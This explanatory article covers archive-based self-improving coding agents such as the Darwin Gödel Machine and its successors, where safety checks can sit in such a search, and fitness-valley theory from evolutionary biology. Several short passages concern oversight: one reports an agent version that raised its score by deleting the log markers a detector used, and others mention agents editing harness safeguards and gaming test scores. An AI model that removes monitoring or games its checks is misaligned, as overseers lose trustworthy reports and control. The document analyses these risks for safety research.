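# Safety checks on single changes, lineages and populations in archive-based self-improvement

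## What is archive-based self-improvement, and where do safety checks enter?

Archive-based self-improvement is a way of building AI agents in which an agent rewrites its own software, a program tests the rewritten version, and the system adds every version that still works to an archive. Later rewrites can start from any version in the archive, including one that scored worse than the version it came from. The method draws on older ideas about self-modifying programs and on evolutionary search, and since 2025 several research groups have run it with large language models. To check that the resulting agents are safe, a developer could test each rewrite on its own, the whole series of rewrites that led to one agent, or all the agents in the archive together, and these tests can give different results.

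### A fixed model inside an editable harness

A language model on its own only generates text from text. To repair a bug in a software project, it needs a surrounding program that supplies instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, stores notes and controls when the work stops. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this program as a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and notes that many researchers now call it a harness. An agent is the model and the harness together.

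Such an agent can improve by retraining the model, which is slow but consolidates what the agent has learned, or by rewriting the harness, which is faster and easier to undo. Most work on archives so far rewrites the harness and leaves the model frozen. The gains can be large, but the model's abilities limit them. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a frozen DeepSeek model rewrote its own harness for a set of text-based games. Its progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI but did not improve at all on NLE, a game beyond the model's abilities.

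The harness also matters for safety because it often contains the logging, permission checks and requests for confirmation. An agent that can edit its harness can edit these too. In one experiment, a version of the agent raised its score by deleting the log markers that a detector relied on.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that improves itself is much older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specified a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software includes a proof searcher and a part that interacts with the environment, which can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest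 of its life. It generates pairs of candidate programs and proofs until it proves that switching to a candidate now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs that candidate, which may replace all of the existing software, including the proof searcher.

This condition is strict because leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching further and finding something better later, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the limits on computing resources. But the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because time or memory runs out.

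A Gödel machine would be unusually simple to check for safety. Only one version exists at a time, and each accepted rewrite replaces the last. A proof about each rewrite covers everything the utility function covers, but it does not protect against hazards the function leaves out.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. They give the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help or confuse the agent depending on the model's training and the task. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), therefore relies on benchmark results instead of proof. A search that follows test scores can get stuck at a version that no single change improves, so the DGM also keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch from any of them.

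### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run begins with a single agent, the founder. In the DGM experiments, the founder was a deliberately simple agent built from a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to resolve reported issues in real Python projects. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages.

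Each iteration opens with the choice of a parent. Any version in the archive with less than a perfect score is eligible, and the system draws version *i* with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the version's benchmark score and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 10 and $\alpha_0$ to 0.5. The left-hand factor of the weight climbs steeply for scores around 50 per cent. The right-hand factor shrinks as a version accumulates children, which pushes the search towards neglected branches.

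Suppose the archive holds the founder A, which solves 20 per cent of the tasks, and its two working children, B at 40 per cent and C at 10 per cent. The formula gives B about an 89 per cent chance of becoming the next parent, C about 6 per cent and A about 5 per cent. C is slightly more likely to be chosen than A, despite solving half as many tasks, because A already has two children and C has none. The SWE-bench runs drew two parents at a time, so C would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of being chosen in the next round.

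Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written like a GitHub feature request. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the patch the parent wrote, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. None of the five fields in its required answer concerns safety. Because o1 receives the private tests, a new version of the agent could hard-code the solutions, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of this.

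The parent then handles the request as an ordinary coding job, with its own repository as the project to change. This produces a child, which uses the same frozen model in a slightly different harness. On SWE-bench, such edits let the agent view selected lines of a file, replace one string without rewriting the whole file, and try again when its patch was empty or touched only test files.

Testing is staged, partly to save money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 per agent. A child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit a codebase. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two then attempts another 140, which gives a more accurate score. On Polyglot, a child must solve over 40 per cent of the first 10 tasks to reach the next 50.

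A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, regardless of these scores. The system discards the rest, and only 51.3 per cent of the versions generated on SWE-bench had basic code-editing ability. A low score only makes a child less likely to be picked in later draws. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent solved fewer tasks than their own parents. By the end of the run, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with the founder's 20 per cent.

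### What *Hyperagents* made editable

The DGM's agents could change their own code, but not the step that proposes changes or the outer procedure that picks parents, runs tests and maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal step editable. A hyperagent is a single editable program that combines a task agent, which solves the problems, with a meta agent, which modifies the code of both. The initial meta agent is given little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase and access to earlier versions and their results. During the runs, hyperagents built performance trackers and a persistent memory of which earlier versions had done well and why.

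The agents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of iterations. They also could not change parent selection, except in a side experiment where the newest version in the archive chose the parents by rules that it could rewrite. Starting from random choice, the agents arrived at well-known search strategies within a few iterations. The average test score reached 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the handcrafted formula, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The arrangement matters more for safety than the scores do, because once one version picks the parents, an edit to that version can determine which unrelated versions become parents.

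### Steps, lineages, clades and populations

We can define some terms using the small archive of A, B and C. Suppose B produces one child, D, and C produces two, E and F. The family tree now has A at the root, B and C on separate branches below it, and D, E and F at the tips.

A *modification*, or *step*, is one change that turns a parent into a child. The five steps in this tree are A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and C to F. A *lineage* is the chain of versions from the founder to a given version, so the lineage of E is A, C, E. A *clade* is a version together with all its descendants. The clade of C is C, E and F, and the clade of A is the entire tree.

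*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) takes the word "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley. Its system chooses parents using a score that pools the test results of a version's whole clade. If C passes 1 test out of 10, E passes 6 of 10 and F passes 5 of 10, C has a clade score of 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent, although it passed only 10 per cent of its own tests.

The *population* is every version that someone can currently run or use as a parent. At this point it has six members. If the operator withdraws C, the population falls to five, but C stays in E's lineage, and E may still contain code that first appeared in C.

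A safety check can examine a single change, a lineage or a population. A check that only compares E with its parent C will miss the absence of a safeguard that C had already lost. A lineage check can compare E with its ancestor A and follow every change between them. Some hazards do not show up in either comparison, such as those that arise when D and E run side by side and write to the same memory file. Only a population check would look for these.

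### The safeguards around the search

Zhang and colleagues had all DGM agents run and edit code in isolated sandboxes, with limited network access and a strict time limit on each execution. An agent could modify only its own Python code, in pursuit of higher scores on coding benchmarks. The archive recorded the lineage of code changes and test results, so researchers could review a version's history or roll it back. The researchers also monitored performance and code changes, and did not deploy the agents in real development environments. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

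None of these precautions tests whether a child is safe. The sandbox and the time limit apply equally to safe and unsafe children, and they no longer apply once somebody takes an agent out of the experiment. People can review the recorded lineage, but the DGM does not require a review before a child enters the archive. It evaluates its modifications without human intervention, and its only gate (a test that a child must pass before acceptance) checks whether the child works as a code editor.

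In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They suggest including safety in the evaluation criteria, and raise the idea of an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The later *Hyperagents* experiments used similar containment, with restricted containers, resource limits and published logs. They also kept the final test tasks hidden from the agents. Zhang and colleagues note that this prevents leaks of the test but does not stop an agent from gaming its training score.

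### Storing a version, breeding from it and using it

A safety gate could control three separate decisions about a version: whether to store it, whether to use it as a parent, and whether to deploy it. The Gödel machine combines all three, because an accepted rewrite immediately becomes the version that both acts and searches for the next rewrite. The DGM combines the first two, since any version in the archive with an imperfect score can be a parent.

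Other systems separate these decisions further. In Zhou's framework, the model commits several candidates after each round, not only the top scorer. It later picks one ancestor to edit, and a final stage exports a single version. The order of events also differs between designs. The DGM tests a child before deciding whether to store it, so even a rejected child has already run in the sandbox. The loop in the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) stores any valid child and scores it later, so a safety gate at storage would have no scores to use. Wang and colleagues also treat creating a child and testing one as separate steps, and their selection rule lets a version with no test results of its own become a parent.

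Storing a version, using it as a parent and putting it to use also carry different risks. A version that is only stored does nothing. A parent runs, because its harness carries out the next edit, and the child inherits its code along with any faults. A version in use exposes people and systems outside the sandbox to whatever it does.

It therefore helps to distinguish two permissions. *Parent eligibility* is permission to serve as the starting point for new versions, and *deployment eligibility* is permission to go into use. An operator can grant either without the other. The operator might keep C available as a parent but bar it from use, and might release E to users without ever creating a child from it.

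## Why keep versions that score worse?

An archive that keeps every working version grows quickly, and each version is another program that somebody may have to check. An operator could reduce the checking by deleting every child that scores below its parent. How much improvement this rule would prevent depends on how often a worse version is a necessary step towards a better one. Evidence from AI agents is suggestive but limited. Experiments on self-copying computer programs, in which researchers could ban harmful changes, provide stronger evidence.

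"Worse" here means a lower benchmark score. A version that solves fewer coding tasks than its parent may still have all of its parent's safeguards.

### Two dips in one lineage

The DGM's best lineage rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, but its score dipped at iterations 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues report that after each dip, the lineage went on to produce an agent that beat all its predecessors. The scores are now dated, since they come from 2025 and the frozen model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The pattern still matters because a rule against lower-scoring children would have ended the lineage at iteration 4.

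However, a lower score does not always mean a worse agent. Most versions attempted at most 60 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 30 per cent, the standard error of its score on 60 tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{60}} \approx 0.059$$

or about 6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 8 points if their errors are independent. A child exactly as good as its parent would then solve at least three fewer tasks about three times in ten.

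The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since parent and child attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones. But the model ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output vary, so even an unchanged agent would not solve exactly the same tasks each time. The choice of parents also adds a bias, because the DGM favours versions with high scores. Some of those scores were high partly by luck, and the children of those versions will tend to score lower even when the edit did no harm. The 140 extra tasks for the leading versions made their scores more precise, but comparing a parent's score on 200 tasks with a child's score on 60 partly compares different tasks.

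Even when a drop in score is real, the change that caused it may have contributed nothing to later versions, which could have succeeded despite it. To find out, someone would have to remove that change from the final agent and test the agent again.

### What the DGM ablations can show

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or altered, which researchers call ablations.

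| Variant | How it makes the next version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Draws a parent from the whole archive, favouring high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Keeps the archive, but the founder writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration | Always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

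The variant without open-ended exploration gained only three points on SWE-bench and finished with the founder's score on Polyglot. This variant builds on every working child, however poor, and discards the parent. Its poor results therefore show the harm of being unable to go back, and don't isolate the value of building on a version that scored worse. The budgets also differed. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and a run of this variant cost about $10,000.

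The greedy variant is a better comparison, because it can always return to its best version and never builds on a lower-scoring one. It finished 10.3 points behind the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is four tasks out of 50, well within the error of a single pair of scores. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy variant's 30.0 per cent would be an unusually poor result for the full system. With only one greedy score per benchmark, it is hard to tell whether the greedy runs were typical.

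The greedy rule also excludes some versions that score higher than their parents. Suppose B improves on the founder by 20 points and its child D improves on B by another five. The greedy rule will edit D and ignore B. Part of the full DGM's lead may therefore come from exploring several good branches at once. A cleaner experiment would keep the DGM's selection formula and exclude only children that score below their parents. Researchers have run a close equivalent on digital organisms.

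### Banning harmful mutations in digital organisms

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population held 3,600 programs and started from an ancestor that could only copy itself. A program that evolved any of nine logic functions received extra processing time and so reproduced faster. Its speed doubled for the simplest functions and rose 32-fold for the hardest, EQU. EQU finds the positions at which two strings of bits agree. It requires at least five NAND operations, and NAND was the only logic operation built into the programs' language.

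When Lenski and colleagues rewarded simpler functions as well as EQU, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million). Populations that went unrewarded for one or two of the simpler functions still evolved EQU in 124 of 360 cases. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

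Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could follow the lineage that led to EQU. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The researchers could calculate each program's fitness by running it, so the 18 decreases were not noise of the kind that affects coding benchmarks.

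Of the 18 harmful steps, 15 cut fitness by less than 3 per cent. Such changes may have survived only because a useful mutation soon arose in the same program and carried them along. But step 110 cut fitness by more than half because it destroyed the ability to perform the simple NAND function. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, and the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues undid step 110 in the first program that performed EQU, the program lost that ability. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and undoing that harmful mutation destroyed EQU in three of the five.

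Biologists call this *epistasis*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. Losing NAND was harmful until the next mutation occurred, and then EQU depended on that loss. The low-fitness program at step 110 lay in a *fitness valley*, a stretch of lower-scoring intermediates between two higher-scoring versions.

Undoing a mutation shows that one program needed it. It does not show that the population would have done worse without harmful mutations, because evolution might have found another route. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, tested this by banning them. Before a new program entered the population, Covert's software ran it on a separate virtual processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, the software dealt with it in one of two ways:

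- Under *reversion*, it undid the mutation. This is simple, but it lowers the overall mutation rate.
- Under *replacement*, it undid the mutation and drew new ones until it found one of a permitted kind. This maintains the mutation rate but produces more mutations of every other kind, including lethal ones.

Covert ran both treatments with and without an exemption for mutations that changed fitness by less than 1 per cent, and a fifth treatment that replaced lethal mutations as well as harmful ones. Each treatment had 50 populations. Only single-instruction changes could occur, so no population could bypass a fitness valley with a double mutation. In all five comparisons, the most common program at the end of a run had significantly higher fitness in the populations that had kept their harmful mutations. Replacing only lethal mutations made no significant difference, which suggests that filtering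 mutations did not in itself hold the populations back.

Covert also restarted evolution from individual harmful mutants and from their parents, to separate real stepping stones from lucky accidents. In one case, the apparently harmful mutation had displaced an optimisation of the program's copying code that more than 10,000 genomes had carried. The optimisation made copying slightly faster, but until it was lost, EQU, a much larger gain, was difficult or impossible to evolve.

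*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) found that the benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared at much higher or lower mutation rates, but persisted when programs could recombine sexually. Populations without neutral mutations could partly make up for their absence by using pairs of mutations, one harmful and one that compensated for the harm.

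Applying these results to AI agents is an inference, and two differences make it less certain. Covert's mutations were random changes to a single instruction, whereas a language model reads the logs of a failure and may rewrite many lines at once, so it might cross a fitness valley in one edit where a digital organism has to go step by step. A DGM run also produces only 80 children, compared with the millions of genotypes an Avida population tries, so a very rare crossing has far fewer chances to occur.

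Still, epistasis could plausibly arise in a harness. Zhang and colleagues tell o1, the model that proposes improvements, that complex tools may need explicit instructions in the agent's own prompt. A child that gains such a tool without the instructions might score below its parent, but a later edit that adds them could raise the score above the parent's.

### Can a search tell which low scorers are promising?

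Harmful mutations that later prove useful are extremely rare, and Covert writes in a blog post on the Avida work that nobody can predict which ones they will be. If the same holds for agents, an archive has to keep many poor versions to retain the few that will prove useful. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) tries to narrow the choice based on what each version's descendants have achieved.

Wang and colleagues call the quantity they want to know *clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP. For a version $a$ in an archive $T$, it is the expected performance of the best agent that $a$'s clade will contain when the search ends:

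$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the search policy, $T_B$ is the archive when the budget runs out, $C(T_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that archive, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. This form of the definition assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. A version with a poor score can have a high CMP if it is likely to have good descendants.

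CMP depends on future results, so HGM estimates it with the pooled clade score, which was 12 passes out of 30 for C in the small archive described earlier. CMP is defined by the best member of the clade, but this estimate averages over all members. HGM reduces the mismatch by running more tests on versions that are doing well, which gives them more weight in the pool.

HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing known successes against untried options. It draws a random number for each version from a beta distribution centred near its clade's pass rate, and the version with the highest draw becomes the parent. Each distribution narrows as results accumulate. A factor that grows as the budget runs out also narrows all the distributions, so the search explores widely at first and concentrates later.

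With that factor at its starting value, C's clade would draw from a distribution with a mean of about 41 per cent. An untested version would draw uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent, and would beat C about 59 per cent of the time. But once a child has scored badly and has no descendants, that score is the estimator's only evidence about it. The estimator can give a weak ancestor a higher estimate once its descendants have done well, but it cannot identify in advance which low-scoring versions will have good descendants.

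Wang and colleagues checked how well benchmark scores predict later success by analysing the search trees from completed runs of three systems. These were HGM, the DGM and SICA, an earlier coding agent that always edits its best version so far. For each version, they correlated the highest score among its descendants with the measure that the system uses to choose parents. That measure was the version's own benchmark score for the DGM and SICA. For HGM, it was the pooled estimate, but they left out the version's own results and the branch containing its best descendant because these would have leaked information about the outcome being predicted.

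A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions that rest on more tests.

| Measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled clade score (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

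A version's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants do. The highest correlation in the first two rows is 0.444, which means the score accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation in later success. This supports keeping versions with middling or low scores, though noise in the scores must explain part of the weak correlation.

The pooled estimate predicts better in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting (0.512 against SICA's 0.444). The three systems also grew different trees, so the comparison does not isolate the estimator's effect. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations after the search had finished, so the pooled estimate could use a version's other branches. During a run, a version that has just entered the archive has no branches yet.

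In a direct comparison, HGM, the DGM and SICA started from the same founder and had at most 800 task evaluations each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the founder scored 40 per cent, HGM's final agent reached 56.7 per cent, the DGM's 53.3 per cent and SICA's 50.0 per cent. SICA's run broke down with repeated errors before it had used half its evaluations. On Polyglot, where the founder scored 20.3 per cent, HGM's agent reached 30.5 per cent, the DGM's 27.1 per cent and SICA's 25.4 per cent. HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks, too few to show that its way of choosing parents finds better agents.

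The savings in computing time were much larger. On SWE-bench, HGM used 517 CPU-hours to the DGM's 1,231, and on Polyglot it used 347 to the DGM's 2,385. But HGM also runs its edits and tests in parallel without waiting for each round to finish, so the savings can't be attributed to the clade score alone.

### What the HGM theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful. The theorem holds in a simplified setting:

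- Only the final agent's performance counts, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
- Evaluation tasks measure that performance, and trials are repeatable, so the expected result does not depend on when a test happens or what came before it.
- The machine knows the utility function completely.
- The budget is finite and known, each self-modification costs exactly one unit of it, and searching for proofs costs nothing.

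In this setting the machine holds one parent and one child at a time. It chooses which of them to edit next and must finally return one of the last two agents. Everything it can still reach therefore descends from the version it chooses, so the expected value of the choice is that version's CMP. Such a machine would accept a child that scored worse than its parent whenever the child's line had better prospects, and it would not need an archive to guard against a wrong choice. A real search lacks this foresight, but its archive lets it return to a version whose value only became clear later.

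The proof applies to the true CMP and gives no guarantee for an estimate based on a few dozen tests. Utility here measures only task performance, so a clade can rank highly while its members lose their safeguards, unless someone tests the safeguards separately.

### Low scorers as a source of evidence

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to HGM, called MGM, that uses old versions differently. MGM keeps HGM's rules for choosing parents but changes the information behind each edit. Earlier systems typically show the editor one failed attempt at one task. MGM can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. Alternatively, it can show the editor attempts at the same task by two agents from different lineages. If one of the two agents solved the task, MGM prompts the other to work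 out what the successful agent did differently and adapt it to its own code.

MGM raised the Polyglot score of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only the harness. This far exceeds the DGM's 2025 results, but part of the difference comes from using a newer model, since MGM's starting score was already higher than the DGM's final one.

The theoretical part of the work cannot settle whether a search needs worse versions, because its model contains no valleys. Liu and colleagues represent an agent as a list of $L$ features, $d$ of which are wrong, and each task requires $k$ particular features to be right. The chance of solving a task is then

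$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

In the model, an agent with 100 features, 40 of them wrong, solves about 22 per cent of tasks if each task requires three correct features. Repairing 20 of the wrong features raises this to about 51 per cent. Edits can also break features, so some versions score worse than their predecessors. But a repair never makes a solved task fail, so there is always a sequence of edits that reaches the best agent without lowering the score at any step.

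MGM shows that a version can be useful without becoming a parent. An agent with a low overall score may have solved a task that a stronger agent failed, and its record on that task can guide the stronger agent's next edit. MGM places the resulting child in the stronger agent's lineage, so the family tree alone is not enough to identify which other version supplied the idea.

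## How does a population cross a fitness valley?

Models from population genetics use a valley's depth and length, the mutation rates and the population size to calculate how long crossing the valley would take. Liu and colleagues' model cannot predict this time for a search. Parts of the population genetics theory apply to archives of agents by inference, but one large difference is that stored versions do not die out as organisms do.

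### A valley with one step down

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, consider a population of $N$ individuals in which every offspring has a single parent. All of them start with the same genotype, which has a fitness of 1. Two mutations can then occur in a fixed order:

- The first occurs at rate $\mu_0$ per individual per generation and lowers fitness to $1-\delta$.
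- The second occurs at rate $\mu_1$ in individuals that already have the first, and raises fitness to $1+s$.

The second mutation helps only in combination with the first, so this is a simple case of epistasis. The model does not include mutations that reverse either step.

Chance as well as fitness affects which genotypes spread. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, illustrate this with the Wright-Fisher model, in which each member of a new generation copies the genotype of a randomly chosen member of the old one. Even if all genotypes are equally fit, the number of copies of each one fluctuates, which biologists call genetic drift. Because of drift, most new mutants leave no lasting descendants, even when the mutation is useful. In Weissman and colleagues' model, the descendants of a single double mutant take over the population with a probability of about $s$,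 the mutant's fitness advantage, so a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage fails about nine times in ten. But drift also occasionally lets a harmful mutation persist or spread, and a population cannot cross a valley without this.

### Sequential fixation

A mutation reaches *fixation* when every member of the population has it. In *sequential fixation*, the whole population first takes on the worse type and later the better one. The probability that the descendants of one harmful mutant take over is

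$$\rho = \frac{e^{\delta}-1}{e^{N\delta}-1}$$

If the mutation is neutral ($\delta=0$), this probability becomes $1/N$, because each of the $N$ individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population. If $N\delta$ is well above 1, the probability is close to $\delta e^{-N\delta}$, which falls exponentially as the population grows or the valley deepens.

New first mutants appear at a rate of $N\mu_0$ per generation, so the average wait for one that will take over is $1/(N\mu_0\rho)$. A successful second mutation then takes about $1/(N\mu_1(s+\delta))$ generations to appear. The double mutant's advantage is $s+\delta$ because it now competes with individuals at the bottom of the valley.

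### Stochastic tunnelling

A large population almost never fixes a harmful mutation, but it can still cross through a small family of mutants. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak named this *stochastic tunnelling* in 2004. Most of the population never has the harmful mutation on its own. For a clearly harmful intermediate, the rate follows in four steps:

1. First mutants appear at a rate of $N\mu_0$ per generation, and each one founds a family.
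2. A family shrinks on average by a fraction $\delta$ per generation. Adding up its members over all the generations until it dies out gives an average total of $1/\delta$.
3. Each member has a chance $\mu_1$ per generation of producing a double mutant, whose descendants take over with probability $s$. A family therefore succeeds with a probability of about $\mu_1 s/\delta$.
4. Multiplying the rate of new families by their chance of success gives a crossing rate of about $N\mu_0\,\mu_1 s/\delta$.

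The second step fails for a neutral intermediate, because its family has no tendency to shrink. Most neutral families die out within a few generations, but the rare large ones contribute far more to crossing. A family survives for $T$ generations with a probability of about $1/T$, and if it does, it typically has about $T$ members. It has therefore had around $T^2$ opportunities for the second mutation. A successful double mutant becomes likely once $\mu_1 s T^2$ is about 1, at $T = 1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$. The chance that a family lasts this long is $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$, so the crossing rate is about $N\mu_0\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$.

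Weissman and colleagues give one formula that covers both cases. A first mutant's family succeeds by tunnelling with probability

$$p = \frac{-\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\mu_1 s}}{2}$$

which agrees with the formula from Iwasa, Michor and Nowak when $\delta$ and $\mu_1 s$ are small. The intermediate counts as neutral if $\delta$ is far below $2\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$, and as clearly harmful if $\delta$ is far above it. Population size does not appear in this condition. A mutation can therefore be harmful enough that a large population would almost never fix it, and still slow tunnelling hardly at all, because the second mutation arrives before selection has had time to remove the family.

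The crossing that Lenski and colleagues recorded in Avida looks like tunnelling, because only two programs ever had the low-fitness genotype from which EQU arose.

### A worked example

Suppose a population of 10,000 has both mutation rates at 0.0001, a disadvantage of 0.05 for the intermediate and an advantage of 0.1 for the double mutant. The intermediate is clearly harmful, because its disadvantage is well above the boundary $2\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$, which is about 0.006. One new first mutant appears per generation on average, and its family succeeds with probability $0.0001 \times 0.1/0.05 = 0.0002$, so the population takes about 5,000 generations to cross.

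At any moment before the crossing, only about 20 of the 10,000 individuals have the first mutation alone, so average fitness barely changes. Sequential fixation is practically impossible in a population of this size, with a probability of about $4\times10^{-219}$ for each first mutant.

If the intermediate were neutral, a reasonable estimate for the crossing time would be 400 to 550 generations, so the valley makes the crossing roughly ten times slower. The simple formula gives only about 320 generations because it leaves out the time that a successful family spends drifting before the second mutation arrives. Adding that time gives about 540. But this calculation assumes that first mutants are rare enough for only one family to matter at a time, which stops being true when $N\mu_0$ reaches 1, as it does here. The formula for larger populations, where successful families compete, gives about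 400. Weissman and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each set of values and found that their theory agreed closely with the results except near this boundary, where its predictions were accurate only to about 30 per cent.

The table applies the same formulas to smaller populations, keeping the other values fixed.

| Population size | Average wait by sequential fixation (generations) | Average wait by tunnelling (generations) |
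|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 290,000 | 500,000 |
| 200 | 21 million | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{24}$ | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | over $10^{218}$ | 5,000 |

Tunnelling becomes the faster route once the population reaches about 110. Near that size both routes are slow, and a population of 50 crosses sooner than one of 200.

These waits are averages, and individual waits vary widely. Bovier, Coquille and Smadi (2018), in *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition*, prove that when mutations are rare enough, the time to cross a valley of any length follows an exponential distribution. The population produces unsuccessful mutants for most of this time, and the successful crossing itself is short by comparison. Because the wait is exponential, a population that has waited 5,000 generations has the same expected remaining wait as it had at the start. In the example, the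 chance of a crossing is about 10 per cent within 500 generations and 63 per cent within 5,000.

### Longer valleys and alternative routes

Suppose the benefit requires three mutations instead of two, and both intermediates are harmful. The family of first mutants must now produce a second mutant before it dies out, and that mutant's family must produce a third. According to Weissman and colleagues, each extra harmful intermediate multiplies the crossing rate by its own $\mu/\delta$. With the example's values this factor is 0.002, so the average wait rises from 5,000 generations to 2.5 million.

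Neutral intermediates add much less delay. A third mutation in the example would make the crossing only about 5.6 times slower, because the rare family that drifts to a very large size has many chances to acquire each further mutation. A valley's length therefore matters most when the valley is also deep.

These figures assume that only one order of mutations works. If $K$ mutations can occur in any order, there are $K!$ routes to the same endpoint. When all the intermediates are clearly harmful, Weissman and colleagues find that the rates of the routes add up, so six routes make the crossing six times faster. The gain is smaller when the intermediates are neutral. For instance, if a neutral first mutation can be followed by any of $M$ useful second mutations, the rate rises only by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$.

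*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly a population crosses a level path, where mutations must occur in a set order, and a valley, where they can occur in any order. It assumes mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole population or is lost before the next appears. Its formula implies that for a population of 100 that needs five mutations to gain a final advantage of 10 per cent, both routes take equally long when the valley is about 4 per cent deep. If the valley is shallower, crossing it is faster than taking the level path.

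### Competition with simple improvements

A population facing a fitness valley may also have access to a single mutation that helps at once. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2014) models how such an uphill mutation competes with a valley crossing that leads to higher fitness. Only one of the two can take over the population. If the uphill type does so first, the population loses the original genotype, from which the valley crossing would have to start.

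The probability of crossing the valley first falls and then rises as population size increases. Suppose the uphill mutation has an advantage of 2 per cent, and the valley and mutation rates are those of the worked example. Ochs and Desai's formulas then give a probability of crossing of about 14 per cent in a population of 20, 1 per cent in a population of 100, and 11 per cent in a population of 10,000. In the smallest population, drift can fix the harmful intermediate. At 100, selection is strong enough to prevent this, but tunnelling is still rare. In the largest population, the uphill type needs hundreds of generations to spread, and during that time the rest of the population keeps producing mutants that could cross the valley.

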